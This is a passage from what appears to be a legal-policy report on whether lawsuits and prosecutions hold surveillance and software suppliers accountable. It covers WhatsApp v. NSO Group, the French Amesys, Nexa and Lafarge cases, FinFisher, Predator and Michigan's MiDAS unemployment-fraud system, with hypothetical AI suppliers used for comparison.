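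The ratio tied the punitive damages to WhatsApp's repair costs, which were about $318 per device. Nobody put a dollar value on the harm the surveillance did to the phones' owners. The final judgment was about $3,200 per device. An NSO executive testified that European governments paid a standard $7 million for a licence to hack 15 devices at a time, so the judgment was less than the price of one licence. In the model of when a supplier would refuse a sale, such a small L would deter almost no supplier.

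### The injunction and its enforcement

On the same day, Hamilton issued a permanent injunction that bars NSO from developing, selling or using any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, and from creating accounts there, without WhatsApp's permission. NSO must also delete code that depends on WhatsApp and data it obtained from the platform. NSO had warned her that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

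She refused in December to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) quotes her finding that NSO had not made "a strong showing" that it would win on liability. NSO is appealing the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. The institute filed a brief in May 2026 arguing that spyware makers can be liable under the CFAA. Access Now and ten other civil society groups asked the court to keep the injunction. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by early December.

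In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. It said it had found new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links, similar to earlier "1-click phishing campaigns", according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). An investigator at Meta also connected 23 new accounts to NSO. He said their registration patterns, device information and links to known NSO infrastructure matched earlier NSO testing, but did not disclose the details.

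Hamilton denied the motion on October 16. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and WhatsApp had offered one declaration whose basis she could not check. She remarked that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

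If WhatsApp explains how it recognises NSO's accounts, NSO can learn to disguise them. MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026) summarises WhatsApp's argument that NSO already routes its activity through anonymous infrastructure to hide the connection. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring disclosure would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry." She has a point about the harm to platforms, but a judge cannot punish a company on evidence it has no way to answer. Courts can limit sensitive evidence to the other side's lawyers and experts, which might have worked as a compromise here if WhatsApp trusted the arrangement.

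Apple also sued NSO, in November 2021, but withdrew the case in September 2024. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* explains that Apple feared having to reveal its own security methods. NSO also used the WhatsApp case to seek information about Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto research group that had investigated Pegasus. The Intercept (2024) reported that NSO obtained thousands of documents about that work from Meta and WhatsApp, though Judge Hamilton refused its first request for help in getting more from Citizen Lab.

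### The people whose phones were hacked

The people NSO's customers targeted received no damages from WhatsApp's victory, and those who brought their own suits have mostly failed. Courts have generally asked whether the plaintiff or the attack had a strong enough connection to the United States.

| Plaintiff | Connection to the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Californian company whose servers NSO used | Won in 2024; NSO's appeal pending |
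| El Faro journalists | Attacks in El Salvador, allegedly through Apple's California servers | Dismissed in September 2026; appeal planned |
| Hanan Elatr Khashoggi | Egyptian citizen who did not adequately allege she was in Virginia during the attacks | Dismissed in 2023; Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2025 |
| A Dutch citizen living in St Maarten | Foreign plaintiff, and an attack that began abroad | Dismissed in September 2024 |

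Staff at El Faro, an independent news organisation in El Salvador, suffered 226 Pegasus infections between June 2020 and November 2021, which intensified around the publication of major stories, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Dada v. NSO Group*. The institute sued NSO on the journalists' behalf in November 2022. They asked the court to make NSO identify and delete the stolen data and name the customer that had ordered the surveillance.

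Judge James Donato dismissed the Salvadoran journalists' suit against NSO in March 2024 under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge decline a case that a court elsewhere should hear. He had refused to dismiss Apple's suit on that ground because California was the best place to resolve Apple's claims (Northern District of California, 2024). In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) revived the journalists' case, with one judge dissenting. The Record's *Appeals court revives Salvadoran journalists' lawsuit against NSO Group* explains that Donato had not properly considered the allegation that NSO created Apple accounts and used Apple's servers in California.

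At a hearing that November, Donato remained doubtful that the journalists' suit belonged in California (Swift, 2025, *US judge skeptical journalists' suit over NSO spyware belongs in California*). On September 30, 2026, the court dismissed the case again, this time for lack of personal jurisdiction, meaning power over NSO for these claims. The journalists' lawyers said they would appeal (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

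Elatr Khashoggi is the widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018. She alleged that NSO's customers had hacked her phones before his death, but the federal court in Virginia never decided whether they had.

These results are hard to defend as policy, even if each judge applied the rules sensibly. The courts gave a remedy to the owner of the servers, which lost less than half a million dollars, but none to the people who lost their privacy. The outcome can depend, though, on where the target was during the attack. Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, sued the Emirati company DarkMatter and three former US intelligence operatives over a similar hack. In August 2025 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the court had jurisdiction, partly because she alleged that the defendants wronged her while she was in the United States (*Opinion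 and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025)).

In August 2026 a Mexican court went directly to the government, ordering the armed forces to hand over their Pegasus contracts, according to El Imparcial's *Tribunal falló en contra de Pegasus, el software de espionaje en México* (2026). The contracts could show who bought the spyware and on what terms, which the El Faro journalists had hoped to learn from NSO.

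### What restrained NSO most

Berger's *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026) uses the suits against NSO in the United States and Israel to examine whether private lawsuits can regulate an industry that governments oversee weakly. NSO's finances suggest that official action hurt the company more than the judgment did.

On November 3, 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which WhatsApp (2022) cited to the Supreme Court. Exporters therefore need a licence to send NSO American goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department said it would normally refuse one. The listing does not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus, but it made NSO a risky partner for banks, suppliers and investors. Later that month the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris discussed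 buying NSO's hacking technology but dropped the idea after the White House objected.

The listing was one of several setbacks for NSO in those months. In July 2021 an international group of news organisations published evidence that governments used Pegasus against journalists and politicians. The Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's immunity claim five days after the listing, and Apple sued about two weeks later. Israel, which must approve NSO's exports, reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. That probably reduced NSO's sales more directly than any American court ruling, because it removed whole governments from the market.

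NSO survived, but in poor financial condition. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified at the 2025 trial that it had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and had only $5.1 million in the bank at the end of 2024. It spent $59 million on research and development that year. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had taken control and invested tens of millions of dollars, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became its executive chairman the next month. The investors bought in after the $167 million verdict, so it evidently did not deter them. NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026, when the Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton said the company's conduct was a reason to keep it there (Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026)).

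The injunction might have hurt NSO more than the judgment, because it bars one way of delivering the product. NSO had an interest in predicting its own ruin, however, and was still in business a year later. The order protects only WhatsApp, and NSO had attacked the El Faro journalists through Apple's systems. The lawsuit alone had not stopped NSO from targeting WhatsApp. According to court records, NSO used another method to attack through the app after WhatsApp sued, until changes to the app blocked that method in 2020.

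Disclosure had a smaller effect on NSO but was useful to the public. The trial record lists 1,223 targets in 51 countries, including 456 in Mexico. NSO had always said that its customers operated Pegasus, but WhatsApp argued from NSO's own documents that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO also admitted that it had disconnected ten government customers for abuse, which shows that it could stop a customer when it chose to.

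Restraining NSO did not necessarily restrain its government customers, because they could buy spyware from other companies. NSO keeps its customer list secret, so it is difficult to say how many did. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that India was looking for spyware with a lower profile than Pegasus. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that spyware from another Israeli-founded company, Paragon, had targeted about 90 users, including journalists. Paragon's customers included Italy and, later, ICE.

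### An AI company that runs its own model

If an AI company in California hosted a model on its own servers for a foreign interior ministry, NSO's argument that the customer operates the product would be weaker, because every request and answer would pass through the company's computers. Its logs could be used to prove the connection between an attack and the supplier, which WhatsApp failed to prove in October 2026. In the Ninth Circuit, the company could not claim the ministry's immunity. An injunction would also be easier to obey and enforce, since the company could switch off the ministry's access.

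The ministry's victims would also avoid the jurisdictional problem that defeated the El Faro journalists. A company can be sued in its home state even over events abroad, though a judge might still decide that another country's courts should hear the case. The victims would still need a cause of action, and the WhatsApp case is a less helpful comparison on that point.

If the ministry's officers tell the model to log in to dissidents' email accounts with stolen passwords, the email provider could sue under the CFAA, much as WhatsApp did, and so might the dissidents. If officers instead upload messages from phones they have seized and ask who organised a protest, the model never enters anyone else's computer, so no platform has its own claim and no platform's terms are breached. The people the police arrest would be left with the kind of state-law claim that the Falun Gong plaintiffs are now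 trying. ELITE's address scores raise the same difficulty, because analysing data that an agency already holds isn't hacking.

The customer's nationality also matters. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigations by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a supplier helping the FBI with an authorised search would have a defence that NSO lacked.

Export blacklisting could hurt a foreign AI company more than it hurt NSO if the company depended on American chips. But the US government would use it against other governments' suppliers, not its own.

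## Amesys and Nexa: criminal complicity in the French courts

Governments rarely blacklist companies from their own country, but in France torture victims and human rights groups have taken two, Amesys and Nexa Technologies, to the criminal courts. The companies sold internet-monitoring systems to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's Egypt, and investigating judges charged both with complicity in torture. Neither has stood trial, but in April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism in Syria, after rejecting some of the same defences.

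### The sales to Libya and Egypt

Amesys signed a contract with Libya in 2007 for a system called Eagle. Systems of this kind copy traffic as it crosses a country's network and reassemble it into emails, chats and web pages, which officers can search by name or keyword. In August 2011, as Gaddafi's government collapsed, Wall Street Journal reporters entered an abandoned monitoring centre in Tripoli and found Amesys manuals and files of people's online conversations. Five Libyan opponents later described abuse including beatings, electric shocks and mock executions, according to an article reposted in Afriques en Lutte's *Libye -Affaire Amesys*.

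The Egyptian sale, in 2014, involved software called Cerebro. *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), cites a French magazine's report that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders to sell to Egypt's new government. FIDH and the French League for Human Rights (LDH) filed the complaints in both cases.

Libya and Egypt have immunity in French courts, as they would in American ones. France can prosecute a foreign torturer who has no French victims, but only if that person is in France, according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2023* (2023). The companies and their managers were already in France.

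### How victims can start a criminal case

Only a prosecutor can bring federal criminal charges in the United States, but in France victims and some associations can file a complaint as "civil parties", which puts the case before an investigating judge even if the prosecutor would rather drop it. The judge can order searches, question witnesses and appoint experts. The civil parties' lawyers can read the file, ask for further investigation, appeal some decisions and claim damages at trial.

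The Libyan case would have ended in its first year without this procedure. FIDH and LDH filed their complaint in October 2011. The following March the prosecutor found insufficient grounds to investigate, but a judge opened an investigation in May. The Paris Court of Appeal let it continue in January 2013, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. Five Libyan victims joined the case that month and testified in the summer. In March 2016 dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light, reportedly showing that the services had used the technology to track, arrest and torture opponents.

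The charge also mattered because French law lets only prosecutors start cases over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity that foreigners committed abroad, but has no such rule for torture.

### The charges and the appeals

French judges charge a suspect during an investigation if they have serious or corroborating evidence that the suspect took part in the crime, which is far less than a conviction requires. In 2017 the judges made Amesys an assisted witness, a lesser status than being charged. In June and July 2021 they charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. One of those charged was Philippe Vannier, who had run Amesys until 2010 (Elzas, 2021, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*).

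In November 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and the two executives but cancelled those against the employees. In *Surveillance and torture in Libya*, FIDH declared that surveillance companies could no longer use ignorance of what their technology does as an excuse. That was premature, since the court had decided only that there was enough evidence to keep investigating.

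The defence and the prosecutor then asked for more investigation. The judges refused, but the Court of Appeal ordered some of it. The judges also appointed a technical expert. They completed the investigation in 2025, according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026). Once an investigation is complete, the prosecutor gives an opinion and the judges decide whether to order a trial. The complaint was filed 15 years ago.

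The Egyptian case has gone worse for the complainants. FIDH and LDH filed it in November 2017, and in 2021 the judges charged four Nexa managers and then the company. They also extended their inquiry to sales to Saudi Arabia, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*. AFP's *Charges dropped against French company over Egypt spyware* (2022) reported that the Court of Appeal quashed all the charges on December 14, 2022, but left the investigation open. The judges have since heard a key witness.

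### Helping knowingly without sharing the aim

A surveillance company can nearly always say that it only wanted to make a sale and did not want anyone tortured. The French Penal Code defines an accomplice as someone who "knowingly" helps another person commit a crime. In the Lafarge case, the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, settled what "knowingly" means for companies.

Lafarge kept a cement plant running in northern Syria during the civil war, while its Syrian subsidiary paid armed groups that included Islamic State (ISIS). Judges charged it in 2018 with complicity in crimes against humanity. A lower appeal court cancelled the charge because the payments were meant to keep the plant open. The complainants appealed, and in its *Decision* (2021) of September 7, 2021, the Court of Cassation disagreed with the lower court. It held that an accomplice must know that others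 are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity, and must help them, but does not have to belong to their organisation or approve of their plan. The judges reasoned that a stricter rule would leave many accomplices unpunished, although such crimes depend on help from many people.

Weill (2026), in *Lafarge trial*, contrasts the French rule with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. American judges still disagree about whether knowledge is enough in civil cases. The French rule would therefore matter to a company like Birch, the hypothetical supplier that kept improving a police agency's AI system after credible reports of unlawful detentions. In France, its lawyers could not rely on the argument that it disapproved of the detentions.

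But the Lafarge ruling is an imperfect fit for sales to governments. ECCHR helped bring the complaint, and its *Historic victory before French Supreme Court on the indictment of multinational Lafarge* (2021) summarises the ruling as covering a knowing transfer of millions of dollars to an organisation whose sole purpose is criminal. Almost any help to such an organisation furthers its crimes. A police or intelligence service also investigates real terrorists and thieves, even under a dictator, so a seller can know its customer well and still plausibly believe that the product will be used for lawful work. The Amesys judges will have to ask what the company knew about torture in Libya, and whether its system helped officers find the people they tortured.

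### Lafarge's conviction

The courts later split the Lafarge case. In January 2024 the Court of Cassation again upheld the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, which is still under investigation. The charge of financing terrorism went to trial in November 2025.

On April 13, 2026, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris convicted Lafarge and eight individuals. Its *Communiqué de presse* (2026) puts the payments to three terrorist groups at €5,593,897, including money for safe passage and purchases from suppliers the groups controlled. The court held that the defendants knew where the money was going and that this was enough to convict them, even though they did not share the groups' ideology. Former chief executive Bruno Lafont received six years in prison and went to jail straight from the hearing. All the defendants appealed on April 28, according to Gide's *Jugement Lafarge* (2026).

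Gide, a business law firm, argues that the court reduced the mental element of the offence to nothing. This criticism is fair for one part of the reasoning. The court found that the defendants could not have been unaware of what the groups were, partly because of press coverage, and that kind of inference can treat what a manager should have known as what he did know. The rest of the evidence was stronger. Internal emails showed managers discussing the arrangements, and some managers disguised the payments in the accounts.

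### The defence that the French state knew

When the Libyan sale became public in 2011, Amesys said that it had signed the contract during a diplomatic rapprochement and that Libya wanted to fight al-Qaeda. Both points have some basis. The EU had lifted its arms embargo on Libya in 2004, and Gaddafi made an official visit to Paris in December 2007.

Nexa Technologies (2024) gave a more specific defence of the Egyptian sale. It said its equipment recorded only which internet addresses connected to which servers, not the content of messages, and that the sale had gone through French export control and "was not denied". In Nexa's account, these were among the reasons the appeal court dropped the charges.

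If Nexa is right that its product collected connection records but not content, it has a good answer to the claim that it sold "spyware". But connection records can still show police who visits a banned website, so the system would not be harmless. The export control argument is weaker, because "not denied" might mean that officials studied Egypt's record and approved the sale, or only that they thought the product needed no licence. The EU added internet surveillance systems to its control list only at the end of 2014, after both companies had signed their contracts.

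In either case, an official who lets goods leave France is not authorising the customer to torture anyone. Lafarge made a related argument, that French intelligence and diplomacy had influenced its decision to stay in Syria. The court found with certainty that nobody had asked the company to stay to serve French interests, and added that the argument would have been legally irrelevant even if true. An appeal court may disagree. The reasoning resembles the American rule that a contractor cannot rely on an authorisation the government had no power to give.

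The state's knowledge can still matter as evidence. If French officials, with their embassies and intelligence reports, saw no danger in a sale, a manager can more easily claim that he saw none either. Amesys would struggle to make that claim convincing if, as the French press reported, it dealt with Gaddafi's intelligence chief, Abdullah Senussi. A Paris court had convicted Senussi in his absence in 1999 over the bombing of a French airliner that killed 170 people.

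### What EU export rules now ask of a seller

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which took effect in its current form in September 2021, controls goods with both civilian and military or security uses. Exporters need a licence for every product on its control list, which now includes internet surveillance systems and tools for operating spyware.

Article 5 extends the rules to surveillance products that are not on the list. If an exporter knows from its own checks that a customer intends to use such a product for internal repression or serious human rights violations, it must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The authority can also require one on its own initiative by warning the exporter. Member states can make exporters report suspicions as well, but the EU-wide duty applies only when they know of the intended use. A company that asks few questions may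 therefore never have to report anything, although the regulation's reference to the exporter's checks implies that it should make some.

Notifying the authority would help a seller that later faced a complicity charge, because it would show that the seller had not hidden the risk. But it would also create a dated record of what the seller knew, so if the government granted a licence and the customer tortured people, the seller could cite the licence but could hardly claim ignorance.

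Article 5 covers only products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. That probably includes an AI system built to search intercepted messages for dissidents, but probably not a general-purpose model that a ministry uses for the same task. The general-purpose model's developer would then have no duty under Article 5 to notify anyone, even if it knew about the use, but it could still be an accomplice under French criminal law.

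### FinFisher and Predator

German prosecutors charged managers of a surveillance company with breaking export rules, so they did not have to prove complicity in torture. FinFisher, a Munich company, made spyware that appeared in 2017 on a fake website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. Four groups, including ECCHR and Reporters Without Borders, filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's offices the next year. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling the spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, under a contract worth about €5 million. Prosecutors had to show that the managers knowingly exported a controlled product, but not how Turkey used it. FinFisher had filed for insolvency in 2022, after prosecutors moved to seize its accounts.

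In Greece, the Intellexa group's Predator spyware targeted journalists, ministers and Nikos Androulakis, now the leader of the socialist party Pasok. Greece's data protection authority identified 87 targets, and the national intelligence service had officially wiretapped 27 of them. On February 26, 2026, an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, two of his associates and a Greek businessman of violating the confidentiality of communications and related offences. The court sentenced each of them to 126 years and eight months, of which Greek law allows them to serve at most eight years, and suspended the sentences pending appeal.

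No official was tried with them. The government has always denied buying Predator, and in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that state agencies had used it. But the overlap of 27 targets is hard to explain as coincidence. If the state was the customer, the convictions punished only its suppliers. The victims could at least show that somebody had hacked phones in Greece, which is a crime there whoever the customer was. People tortured by a foreign government have to connect a company's product to their torture in another country.

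### Prosecution compared with a civil suit

American plaintiffs can sue without anyone's permission, but since *Cisco* most foreign victims have had no federal claim to bring. French victims can rely on existing crimes because the Penal Code already covers accomplices. Weill counts at least 13 French proceedings against companies and executives for complicity in international crimes as of 2025. Most began with complaints by NGOs, but these complainants cannot force a trial. In the Libyan case, the investigating judges decide whether to hold one, and they can still dismiss the case.

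Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil ones, which favours the companies. But French judges collect evidence themselves before anyone decides whether the case should proceed, while American plaintiffs, like the Falun Gong members who sued Cisco, must usually survive a motion to dismiss before they can demand documents. In the Amesys case, the judges questioned the company's staff and had an expert examine the technical evidence. A French investigation would also suit a claim against an AI supplier, because the judges could seize its logs.

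Both systems are slow. The Lafarge complaint took nine and a half years to reach a first judgment, and the appeals are still to come. Weill describes company lawyers repeatedly appealing procedural rulings, which is also how CACI delayed the Abu Ghraib suit. She adds that American prosecutors thought the French were too slow and reached a guilty plea with Lafarge in 2022.

Prosecution can send executives to prison, which a civil suit cannot, but it has no similar advantage against the company. Lafarge's French fines total €5.7 million, barely more than it paid the armed groups, and four executives share liability for most of the fines. Its American plea required it to pay about $780 million. French law sets no fine for individuals who commit torture, which limits a company's fine for torture to €1 million, about a quarter of the judgment against NSO. Even if conviction were certain, a fine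 that small would barely change L in the model of when a supplier would refuse.

Managers, however, risk prison. An accomplice to torture faces the same sentence as the torturer, with a maximum of at least 15 years, and no government indemnity can cover a prison term. A manager deciding whether to approve a sale might care more about a small chance of prison than about a large fine borne by the company's shareholders.

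The Lafarge court held that financing terrorism harms only the public interest, so individuals could not be civil parties. The 190 former employees who had applied received nothing, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), although the court accepted seven associations as civil parties. Torture has direct victims, so the Libyans in the Amesys case could claim damages if it ends in a conviction.

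### New names and new owners

The French technology group Bull bought Amesys in 2010 and sold its interception business in 2012, after the Libyan scandal. The buyers continued that business as Nexa. Bull became part of Atos in 2014. Nexa, which denies any part in the Libyan sale, says that Amesys is now called Advantix and belongs to Atos.

Changing a company's name does not end its criminal liability, and since 2020 the Court of Cassation has allowed judges to fine some companies for offences committed by a business they absorbed. But when a company sells a product line, the people and the technology can move to a new company while the old one keeps the legal risk. The sale to Egypt came about two years after Bull sold the interception business, when the Libyan investigation was already under way. The investigation evidently did not stop the people involved from selling to another authoritarian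 government.

In 2019 Nexa joined the Intellexa alliance, and the Athens court later convicted the alliance's founder. Nexa says it ended its activities in 2022, the year after the charges, but gave no reason. The prosecution may have contributed, but so may other pressures. Nexa also says its customer, Egypt, removed the system around 2019 and replaced it with other products.

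## Michigan's automated fraud accusations and the software firms behind them

French courts could not reach the Libyan and Egyptian governments, so victims of those governments could pursue only the sellers. People whom Michigan wrongly accused of unemployment fraud sued both the state and its suppliers over the same software, and the state paid more than a hundred times as much as the suppliers did.

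From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people who had claimed benefits. FAST Enterprises built MiDAS by adapting its commercial software. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, advised the agency and managed the project.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described the process in December 2020:

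1. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with other records, such as wages reported by employers, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, which did not explain the suspicion or warn that silence would count as fraud.
3. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded that the person had deliberately misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the person denied any intent.
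4. It sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. The agency could also take part of the person's wages.

Staff could carry out most of these steps, but they applied the same decision rules as MiDAS, which were known as logic trees. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not judge, so it often inferred intent when people did not reply. Many people had stopped claiming benefits by the time it wrote to them, and some had moved. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and the agency emailed her the following May to check her online account. She did not respond. A year later she owed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails.

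The agency also used a method called income spreading, in which it took the quarterly total an employer reported and divided it evenly across the 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, she would appear to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks when she earned nothing. Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, said this had happened to her. Her notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks, and MiDAS charged her $24,530.

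### How often it was wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases, and a first state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). That review covered 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The state auditor had already found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

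The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. In most of these cases, the person had unintentionally received too much money. They might still have had to repay it, but they did not owe the penalty, which was often larger.

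The court said MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", but a machine-learned system could share its main faults. An agency could treat a person's silence as guilt just as easily when a model flagged them as when a rule did. A human reviewer would help only if they questioned the system's evidence. Partway through reviewing the cases that involved staff, Michigan's agency traced 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

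Lawyers could read MiDAS's rules and ask who wrote each one. The fault would be harder to find in a model trained on past decisions, which has no written rules to trace. If Michigan had trained such a model on MiDAS's findings, most of the examples would have been wrong, and the model would probably have learned to treat people who don't reply as guilty. But a supplier that chose the training data and the method could hardly say that it had only coded the agency's rules.

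### When a supplier acts under colour of state law

Cahoo and four other people sued in federal court in March 2017. Michigan's immunity kept them from recovering damages from the state in that court, so they sued agency staff and three contractors under Section 1983, the civil rights statute. One of the contractors, SAS Institute, was no longer a defendant by late 2020. Only one claim survived, that the defendants had deprived the plaintiffs of property without the adequate notice and fair hearing that due process requires.

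Section 1983 covers a private company only if it acts "under colour of" state law. The state must be closely linked to the particular conduct that the plaintiff challenges, and relying on government contracts for income is not enough by itself. In January 2022, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson found such a link for both firms. Their employees worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager, Clay Tierney.

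This was close to Crawford and Schultz's proposal that courts sometimes treat a vendor as part of the state. That approach would probably cover an AI company whose engineers work inside an agency, but not one like the hypothetical Alder, which sells a general-purpose model through an ordinary account.

The firms did not gain the state's protections. In Michigan's federal courts, a private company sued under Section 1983 cannot claim qualified immunity, but it can argue that it acted in good faith. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions and that no law at the time forbade automated decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* in March 2021. The good-faith defence protects people who rely on a law that a court later strikes down, whereas Michigan law at the time required the agency's representatives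 to examine claims. Lawson compared FAST's position to the "just following orders" defence. The *Yearsley* defence for federal contractors might also have failed here, because it requires a valid authorisation.

### Who caused the accusations

The plaintiffs had to prove that each firm helped cause the violation, which was hard because the firms and the agency shared the work.

| Decision | The suppliers' part | The agency's part |
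|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as fraud | FAST programmed the rule, and CSG advised the agency to emphasise it | Already had the policy before it worked with FAST |
| Averaging wages | CSG recommended it for cases without credible earnings information | Adopted it |
| Removing the human | CSG helped write a tender requiring decisions "without staff intervention", but elsewhere recommended review by an examiner | Chose full automation |
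| Wording the questionnaire | FAST had to supply templates, and witnesses disagreed about whether its staff helped write the text | Wrote or approved the text, and ignored CSG's advice to make it clearer |

Even CSG's proposal for a human examiner was weak, because the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

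The firms argued that they could not have caused the harm unless they had some control over the officials' decisions. Lawson asked instead whether those decisions were foreseeable. He cited a case in which a probation department was liable for recommending a treatment programme with religious content, even though a judge had issued the final order. Michigan had hired CSG for its expertise, so it was a "natural consequence" that the agency would follow its advice. Lawson found FAST's argument stronger, since the firm may have had little influence over the policies. He still left the question for a jury, partly because FAST had agreed to make the system comply with federal and state law.

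The consultant that wrote no code was therefore in a weaker position than the company that built the system. Advice might expose an AI supplier to liability in the same way. Suppose a supplier sells a state agency a model that scores benefit claims for fraud, and recommends that an investigator check every high score. The agency later drops the check to save money. The supplier could say it had warned against this, but if it had promised fewer investigators in its sales pitch, a jury might well find the agency's decision foreseeable.

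### The officials' immunity and the suppliers' settlement

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, denied the agency's officials qualified immunity early in the case. It also rejected the argument that the software was to blame, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself."

By June 2023 only two officials remained as defendants, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for them two to one in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Evidence gathered since 2019 showed that the state had refused the four remaining plaintiffs new benefits, or taken their wages or tax refunds, months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. It had not cut off benefits that any of them were still receiving. No earlier case had clearly established that refusing benefits or taking money in these circumstances was unconstitutional. Chief Judge Sutton agreed that it made no sense to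 let a computer decide whether someone intended fraud, but wrote that he would have reached the same result if staff had done all the work.

Judge Batchelder, dissenting, thought that the plaintiffs lost their property when the agency declared them guilty, so a later appeal could not cure the lack of a hearing. She wanted a jury to decide the case. Her view fits better with what happened to people who learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. But the majority had good reason not to hold these two officials responsible for letters that never arrived, because the evidence did not connect either of them to the problem, and as a result no official was held accountable for it.

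The ruling left FAST and CSG as the only defendants, as the argument that immunity shifts accountability to suppliers would predict. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in January 2024 in exchange for a settlement (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The four plaintiffs received $180,000 in total (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). Both firms said they would have won at trial, and FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded that FAST was not responsible.

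The plaintiffs' cases had weaknesses that had little to do with the software. Two plaintiffs had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency while they were bankrupt. Officials' immunity can also help a supplier at trial, because the supplier can blame officials from whom the plaintiff can no longer collect, much as Fluor intends to blame the Army.

The number of people the suit covered mattered even more. In December 2020 Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone whom MiDAS had accused. Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it* reports that the state had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, and $180,000 is less than 0.4% of that. If 40,000 people had each received the same average of $45,000, the total would have been $1.8 billion. In the model of when a supplier would refuse a sale, whether a court lets thousands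 of people sue together may change L more than anything the supplier did.

### How the state became liable

Grant Bauserman collected benefits until March 2014. That December the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it admitted that he had been eligible, and it later returned his money. He and two other men sued the agency in the Michigan Court of Claims.

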